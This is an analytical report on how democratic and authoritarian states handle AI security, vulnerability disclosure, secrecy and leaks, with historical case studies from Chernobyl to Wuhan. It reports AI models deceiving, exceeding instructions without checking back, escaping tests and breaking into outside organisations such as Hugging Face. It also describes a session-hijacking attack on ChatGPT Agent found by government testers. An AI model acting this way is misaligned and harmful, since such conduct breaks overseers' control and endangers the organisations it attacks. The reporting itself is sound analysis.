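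It is harder to establish whether the intelligence services use the reports. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* noted that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and described the new rules as a likely reason. Better training for hackers could also have produced the increase. In 2017, Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, found that a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security was slow to publish serious flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. When the company checked again in 2018, at least 267 entries had been backdated, which hid the delays.

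All three organisations are American, and Microsoft is a frequent target of Chinese hackers. None of them traced a particular attack back to a report made to the ministry, but Cary and Del Rosso have specific evidence about who receives the reports. Chinese intelligence can very likely see the flaws and probably uses some of them, though how many is unknown.

### What democratic agencies withhold

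Intelligence agencies in democracies also keep some security flaws secret so that they can exploit them. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide case by case whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw, under a charter the White House published in 2017. The charter favours disclosure, but agreements with contractors or foreign governments can restrict what the officials may reveal. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The Office did not report how many flaws the government kept secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar process in 2018.

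The main difference is that the American process covers flaws the government discovers or buys, while China's rules oblige companies to hand over theirs. The EU has moved closer to China's approach with its Cyber Resilience Act. From September 2026, the act is due to require manufacturers to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In a 2023 open letter, security experts objected that governments would acquire a list of unfixed flaws, which they could misuse or lose to hackers. The EU requirement is still much narrower than China's because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

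AI weakens the case, on both sides, for keeping software flaws secret. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody else finds a flaw, an agency that keeps it secret has an 89% chance of still being the only one who knows about it after a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the agency's chance falls to 28%. One PHP fault was reported three separate times in two weeks, so an agency would be unwise to assume that nobody else will find an important flaw.

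### Voluntary cooperation

Most other cooperation between Western governments and AI companies is voluntary. The closest such cooperation is in testing models. In August 2024, the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. UK AISI also works with both companies. Neither institute can block a release, and both need the companies' consent to access models, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access.

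OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) how CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of hijacking agents could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company has little reason to publicise a case in which it ignored the testers.

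The open letter of August 2026 was more ambitious but much less specific. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) places it in the aftermath of incidents in which AI models escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations. More than 100 companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). In the text, which appears in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask every organisation to treat security almost as urgently as a live incident. They want security companies to help hospitals and water utilities, governments to pay for defences and share intelligence, and AI developers to provide money, training and access to models.

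The letter sets no deadlines and commits no signatory to a particular sum. Its signatories also sell much of what it recommends buying. It goes further than the Five Eyes statement in asking AI companies to support the maintainers of open-source software. It recommends nothing for ordinary citizens to do, although an earlier plan, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), listed helping users protect themselves among its five aims.

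Companies signed the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay may also be reluctant to fail them, which is Karpf's objection to outside evaluators.

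| Arrangement | Legal force | Delivered by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI and UK AISI | Voluntary | Tests of major models, and fixes for some of the flaws found |
| Project Glasswing | Voluntary, on Anthropic's terms | 217 flaws marked as fixed |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | Voluntary, on OpenAI's terms | The audit that led to the PHP fixes, among others |
| Open letter on cyber defence | Voluntary, without deadlines | Over 100 signatories |
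| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Agreement on dates, none of which has passed |

The arrangements between governments and companies that have achieved the most give a few skilled people access to a particular system and make someone responsible for fixing the problems they find. Broad appeals have so far mainly gathered signatures.

### Estonia's design

Estonia has thought through a whole-of-society approach in more detail than most countries. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine for a small state that faces more attacks than it can stop. Ten people wrote it, including senior officials, a professor, and staff of two banks and of Nortal, a company that builds government IT systems. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents the doctrine as a white paper, so its proposals are not law.

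No country can prevent every attack, so the aim is to keep attacks from being decisive. Parliament would name a short list of functions that the country cannot lose for more than a few minutes, such as emergency lines, the population register and payments between banks. Other essential services, such as tax offices and most of the health system, could run at reduced capacity for hours or days. Everything else would have to meet a basic standard.

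| Stage | Government | Companies that run essential services | The rest of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Lists vital functions in law, maps its systems and gives defenders limited powers in advance | Undergo independent audits, close unnecessary access and practise with backup systems | Universities train specialists, reservists exercise with professionals, and schools teach people to check official channels |
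| During an attack | Isolates affected systems and can order a switch to a backup | Switch to backups and disclose serious incidents within 24 hours | Reservists reinforce the response, and citizens check rumours against signed official statements |
| After an attack | Explains what happened and submits its use of emergency powers to the courts | Repair systems, and face suspension if they remain unsafe | Independent investigators report, and citizens can challenge misuse of their data |

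The advance powers address Gardels's complaint that democracies are slow. Defenders could act within hours under rules that parliament had already approved, and AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. Judges would review the decisions later. Leaving review until afterward does little harm when the action is easy to reverse, but Raieste and colleagues acknowledge that a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze payments, and a court can't undo the harm to a patient.

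In 2017, researchers told the Estonian government about a flaw in the chip used in about 750,000 of the country's identity cards. The government informed the public within days and later suspended the cards' certificates. Public services kept running during the emergency because people had other ways to prove their identity online. Estonians can also use a log, in place since 2017, to see which officials have looked at their personal data.

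A capable authoritarian state could copy much of the doctrine. Raieste and colleagues cite Singapore as a model for planning a national workforce, and audits, backups and reservists don't require free elections. Such a state would find it much harder to copy court review, rehearsals with the press and a citizen's right to see who has searched their records, because each allows somebody outside government to embarrass it. These measures are also meant to protect the public from the defenders. Raieste and colleagues warn that an attacker can win by provoking a democracy into becoming a surveillance state.

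The doctrine has gaps. It gives no overall cost, and several of its authors work for organisations that would receive money or authority under it. It also deals with attacks on Estonia's own systems. A country without a frontier developer can do little to stop a foreign company from losing control of a model, though a tested backup would help it cope with the consequences.

### The Pentagon, the NSA and the companies

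Cooperation between the American government and its AI companies has also broken down. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions.

Courts have disagreed over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence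 its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government reasonably argues that an army can't depend on a tool that its maker might alter or withdraw in the middle of an operation, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. Raieste and colleagues similarly worry that a foreign supplier could withdraw a service when a state needs it most, but they recommend choosing suppliers carefully, writing exit rights into contracts and keeping a backup. The Pentagon could likewise have bought from a competitor without labelling Anthropic a danger, and the label may discourage other companies from stating any limits.

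Anthropic's refusal acted as a check by bringing a disagreement about surveillance and weapons into open court. The check is weak, however, because a company can change its mind when it needs a contract, and a rival may accept the terms the company rejected. Legislation on mass surveillance would bind the government and all its suppliers.

The second dispute concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find weaknesses in it and told the government. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses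 posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It could want a pause to give defenders time to replace weak systems, or to exploit the weaknesses first, and outsiders can't tell which. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The PHP reports suggest she is right. Still, the companies' reply leaves the public knowing that the weaknesses exist and that the NSA asked for a pause, but with no way for independent cryptographers to check whether the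 companies are right about the danger.

Companies can also capture the state by shaping rules to suit themselves. The risk is greatest where officials depend on a company for the information they need to regulate it, as CAISI and UK AISI do when they test unreleased models. The auditors under the accord will be in a similar position. There is no clear proof that capture has happened in these cases, and CAISI's discovery of flaws in ChatGPT Agent is weak evidence against it. But companies decide how far to cooperate under nearly every arrangement in the table. The Pentagon dispute also shows that the same government can be lenient about safety and harsh when a company limits military use.

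### How China directs its companies

China's government has more ways to direct companies than democratic governments do, and fewer people can object. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Large private companies have Communist Party committees, and the state sometimes buys a small stake with a board seat, as it did in 2021 when it bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary. Regulators can also withhold the approvals a company needs to offer an AI service to the public. A Chinese developer could not realistically refuse a military contract on principle and then sue the defence ministry.

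American companies have less protection in secret matters than in public ones. When Yahoo challenged surveillance orders in 2007, it had to do so before a secret court. The court ruled against Yahoo in 2008, and the public learned most of the details only in 2014. The difference between democratic and authoritarian systems is largest when a company can speak openly, as Anthropic did.

The Chinese tools should make cooperation faster, but they did not appear to do so in the best-documented case involving a software flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in software worldwide. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as most security researchers would recommend. According to Chinese press reports cited by Reuters, China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on sharing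 threat information for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

The penalty gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to inform the state early, which could help the state protect its own networks. It also gives them a reason to hesitate before warning foreigners, which matters because most important software has maintainers and users in many countries. Despite its powers over Alibaba, the ministry learned of the flaw from somebody else, about two weeks after the foundation did.

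## Case histories of secrecy and leaks

A state or company may hide a dangerous technology from people who might use it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they restricted access to their cryptography findings. It may also hide bad news, such as a laboratory leak, from people who could do something about it. Authoritarian states have more power to do both, so they gain from secrecy only if hiding dangerous technology helps them more than hiding bad news hurts them.

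A well-documented case can show that something happens, such as frightened officials concealing an epidemic, but not how often it happens. The historical record is also skewed, as official Covid-19 death counts were, because outsiders expose a larger share of cover-ups in open states. Secrets that were never exposed are missing from the record, so known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

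### China's proposed limits on exporting AI

Chinese companies published many of their best models as open weights before the government tried to control the technology's spread. These releases suited the government in some ways. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once its weights are public, which reduces China's dependence on Nvidia's software.

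On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce ministry's text (2026) invited comments until 15 November but immediately required exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner.

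Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, gives the thresholds from the draft's annex. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights)
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first two conditions can give different answers. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is:

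operations ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × tokens of training text

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token would take about 9 × 10^24 operations on 30 trillion tokens. This is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are over the size threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

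But the draft would do little to keep frontier weights in China. It exempts technology that is already public, and future open releases would get licences almost automatically, as the ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites and apps. A company would need a licence to install such a model on servers abroad, but the terms would be easier if it used its own cloud. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the next month.

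The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require licences for AI that helps find software flaws. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But a strong general-purpose model can do both tasks, and anyone can download one once its weights are public. The ban would probably achieve little unless officials also used the licensing system to stop some open releases.

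The draft makes more sense as a way to control private deals. The founders of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China's government ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026, and Manus became independent again in August. China may still impose stricter limits. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

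In the United States, the Biden administration issued a similar rule in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Both governments chose the same computing threshold and left open release largely unrestricted, so these controls show little difference between the regimes.

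### Travel limits on researchers

The difference is much clearer in how the two governments treat people. Bloomberg reported that China made leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get permission to travel abroad. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described a system of prior approval, not a complete ban, and expected the list of people to grow, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026).

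China's State Council has published a related regulation (2026), which took effect on 15 September. It lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials don't have to tell the person about the ban if doing so might affect national security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warns that outsiders won't know how widely China applies the rules until it has used them.

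An American court would be very unlikely to let the government forbid a private engineer's children to take a foreign holiday. The power to impose such limits gives authoritarian states an advantage in keeping secrets, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows why a government might want it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built a programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected on a trip to France in 1989. But travel limits may also lead ambitious Chinese researchers to emigrate early in their careers, before the state considers them important enough to restrict.

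### Theft and copying of American AI

The best-proven theft of American AI secrets was by an insider. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files explained how to build and run AI supercomputers but did not include a model's weights. Prosecutors said that he pasted material into a notes application and saved it as PDFs to avoid detection, and that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Google found out months after he had copied most of the files.

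According to The New York Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff and the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper revealed the breach in July 2024, more than a year later, after people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

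Model weights have leaked too. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither case involved a foreign spy, but successful espionage may go undetected because spies try to leave no evidence.

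A company can distil a rival's model by querying it, without breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a regular customer could easily reach, so the accounts would be hard to spot individually. Anthropic based the accusation on its own records, such as internet addresses and account details, and has not had to prove it in court. InternetUA reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China has since investigated whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' requests to Claude.

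Secrecy offers little protection against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, because a developer cannot sell access to a model and also hide its answers. An article in Lawfare argues that sanctions and export controls won't stop distillation either, since they restrict what Chinese companies can obtain but leave in place local subsidies for building models. Announcement No. 48 likewise doesn't prevent foreigners from distilling Chinese models. Both governments have accused the other side of distillation.

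### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND judged that no developer could reach that level at the time, and that reaching it would take years of work and government help.

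When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim it could stop sophisticated state attackers. One of its new measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the security team much more time to notice a theft. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but over 18 days at a hundredth of that speed.

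This measure does not protect ideas for training models, which an engineer can explain in conversation. American developers therefore have a reasonable chance of protecting their weights better without travel bans, but a much smaller chance of keeping their methods secret. Chinese developers face the same problem. Those who publish their weights have less that can be stolen, but they still have unreleased models and methods to protect.

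### The Manhattan Project

Democracies can run huge secret programmes when they consider the threat serious enough. From 1942 to 1945 the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion, with roughly 125,000 workers at its peak. General Leslie Groves controlled its sites, staff and suppliers. Most workers knew only what their own jobs required, and newspapers followed official requests not to mention atomic research. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

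Germany and Japan, as far as anyone knows, learned little about the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, wanted its scientists to discuss problems across groups so that they could solve them faster. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

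A frontier AI developer faces the same trade-off between sharing ideas inside the laboratory and limiting what one spy can learn. Unlike Groves, it also needs customers, and someone with a subscription could copy its model by asking it questions.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy also hid experiments on people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without informed consent. In 1947, a commission official ordered that documents about human experiments be kept secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In 1993, the reporter Eileen Welsome identified many of the patients in The Albuquerque Tribune, and a presidential committee then investigated.

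### Four accidents and an epidemic

In the table, the last two columns give the most important fact that officials withheld and roughly how long they withheld it.

| Event | When officials first told the public | Withheld for longer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion, Soviet Union, 1957 | 1989 | The accident itself | 32 years |
| Windscale fire, United Kingdom, 1957 | Within two days | The full inquiry report | 30 years |
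| Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Soviet Union, 1979 | Within weeks, with a false cause | The leak from a military laboratory | 13 years |
| Chernobyl explosion, Soviet Union, 1986 | After almost three days | Faults in the reactor's design | About 5 years |
| Covid-19 in Wuhan, China, 2019–20 | Within days of the first alarms | Spread from person to person | About 3 weeks |

The delays became shorter over time, but some of this was due to technology rather than greater government openness. By 1986 other countries could detect radiation within days, and by 2019 a doctor could warn colleagues from a phone.

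### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them south. At least 66 people died. Local doctors did not know that the laboratory worked with anthrax, and they needed more than a week to identify the disease. Officials then blamed infected meat. The authorities gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they never told residents that the danger had come through the air.

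More people probably died because of the delay. Many victims fell ill more than a week after the leak, and some after several weeks, so an immediate warning would have given doctors time to protect them with antibiotics. Nobody can say how many they would have saved, because it is unclear how soon the laboratory noticed the leak.

The false story lasted for years. The KGB confiscated medical records, but two pathologists hid notes and tissue samples. When Soviet officials presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a leading American expert on biological weapons, found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, who had led the regional Communist Party during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues then went to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on 2 April.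 They published this in 1994, when Russia was much more open.

An AI developer could deceive outside experts in a similar way if it controlled all the records of an incident. Independent investigators would need access to the developer's logs and staff, just as Meselson needed access to the city.

### Chernobyl

Secrecy contributed to the Chernobyl accident and delayed the response. Inserting the reactor's control rods, which should have shut it down, could briefly increase its power under some conditions. Tests at another plant had revealed this in 1983, but the designers did not fix the fault in time, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. Early on 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded.

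Soviet authorities began evacuating Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people next to the Chernobyl plant, about 36 hours after the explosion. They told the wider public nothing until the evening of 28 April 1986, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

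Much of the harm fell on children, who drank milk containing radioactive iodine. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a warning is most useful in the first days. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been under 18 in the worst-affected areas, and 15 of them had died. Contaminated milk caused a large share of the cases. A prompt warning could have prevented many of them, but not all.

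Poland, also under Communist rule, detected the radiation from Chernobyl on 28 April and began giving out protective iodine the next day. More than ten million children and adolescents received it. An authoritarian government could therefore act quickly on bad news once it had some, though Polish officials had less to hide because Poland was not responsible for the accident.

In August 1986, a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts an unusually detailed account of the Chernobyl accident, but it blamed the operators and said too little about the reactor's design. Soviet investigators properly acknowledged the design faults in 1991, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their conclusions a year later.

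### The first weeks in Wuhan

By 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had a laboratory report that pointed to a virus like SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in 2003. One of them, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates in a private chat. City health officials confirmed an outbreak on 31 December, after their internal notices had leaked, but said they had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Four days after Li's warning, police reprimanded him and accused him of spreading false statements.

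Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome of the COVID-19 virus in the first days of January 2020. It became public on 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai shared it through a foreign colleague without official permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. According to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The public learned on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and the government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. By then about five million people had left the city, according to its mayor.

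National authorities therefore took part in the concealment along with frightened local officials, since for six days they were more worried in private than they admitted in public. In a Nature study, Lai and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls one week earlier, 86% fewer if two weeks earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier.

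A 66% reduction in a week implies that cases were doubling about every four and a half days. At this rate, they multiply by about 2.5 in six days, so controls imposed six days earlier would have prevented roughly 60% of the cases. This is a rough estimate of the harm the silence caused, since the government might not have locked down the city immediately even if it had told everyone the truth on 14 January.

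By the end of January 2020, every government knew that the COVID-19 virus spread between people and that China had closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Many democracies still did little for weeks. Honest information made an early response possible, but leaders also had to be willing to act on it.

### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two nuclear accidents, one in a democracy and one in an authoritarian state, happened 11 days apart in 1957. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people, many only after months of exposure, without telling them the real reason. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government confirmed it in 1989. The CIA had known about the accident for years and had also kept quiet.

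On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found that a reactor producing plutonium for bombs was on fire. The authorities admitted the accident within two days and soon banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. They could hardly have kept the ban secret, since farmers had to pour their milk away. The ban protected local children from radioactive iodine, which later harmed children around Chernobyl, although the Windscale fire released far less of it than the Chernobyl accident did.

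The government concealed the reasons for the fire, however. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the full report of the official inquiry, which described failures in organisation and equipment. He published a shorter account that put more of the blame on the staff. He did this because he worried about public confidence in the nuclear industry and was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear secrets again. Opposition politicians and journalists could question the government, but they did not get the full report.

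The full inquiry report on the 1957 Windscale fire came out in January 1988 because British law opened most government records after 30 years. In 1983, John Urquhart, an independent researcher, had noticed that official estimates of the harm left out polonium, a highly radioactive element released by the fire. British openness worked well for the immediate danger, such as contaminated milk, which people could see, but badly for the underlying faults, which only insiders understood. An AI developer's failed safety tests are more like those faults than like the milk, and 30 years is far too long to wait for their disclosure.

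## What civil society and public opinion have changed

The causes of the Windscale fire stayed secret for 30 years because few people outside the nuclear programme knew them. In September 2026, employees of American AI companies began describing their employers' faults in public. The following three months test whether outside pressure changes how companies and governments handle AI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What happened next |
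|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Dozens of members of Congress call for action |
| 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | Outside evaluators start work at Anthropic, which also delays training its next model |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| 3 October | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI | OpenAI lists safety measures it is taking |
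| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI | It demands testimony from Anthropic executives |
| 16 October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft AI bill | Anthropic promises to rewrite part of it |

The order of events does not prove that one event caused the next. Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, credits Coxon with starting the wider debate, but the debate was older. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to help control the pace of AI development.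 OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and that breach could have prompted much of what followed even if nobody had resigned.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was real but inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make these decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

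Coxon got Congress's attention. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes proposals for a select committee, a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as publicity for the company. But the Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

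Some of the proposals also predated the resignation. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, mentions a bipartisan House bill from July that would require independent security audits, and a Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature must have passed the bill by August, when its session ended.

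Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He does not give Coxon's resignation as a reason, though it may have affected when he published.

Anthropic then did more than Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that the promised outside evaluators have begun work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training Anthropic's next model, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before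 using it in research to make future models more capable.

These are real sacrifices if the account is accurate, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders don't know the original schedule, and a company could present a delay it needed anyway as caution. The evaluators could help settle this if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

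Amodei also describes how one company's reputation can put pressure on others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those employers become much more interested in the practice. The account flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible because a company that needs a small number of unusually skilled people has to care what they think. This dependence may explain why employees' complaints affected companies faster than voters' concerns affected Congress.

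### The shelved model and Robinson's essay

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

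The newspaper's report could have prompted OpenAI to speak that day, but the company had already decided to shelve the model. The evidence against the model came from OpenAI's own tests. Months of criticism could have made the company stricter about the results, but none of the reports shows that, and OpenAI had good reason to be strict anyway because its agents had just attacked Hugging Face. It had also stopped training its most advanced models and warned over 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

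Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, published his criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account, quotes his argument that learning by trial and error guarantees failures, which grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague who had experience making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

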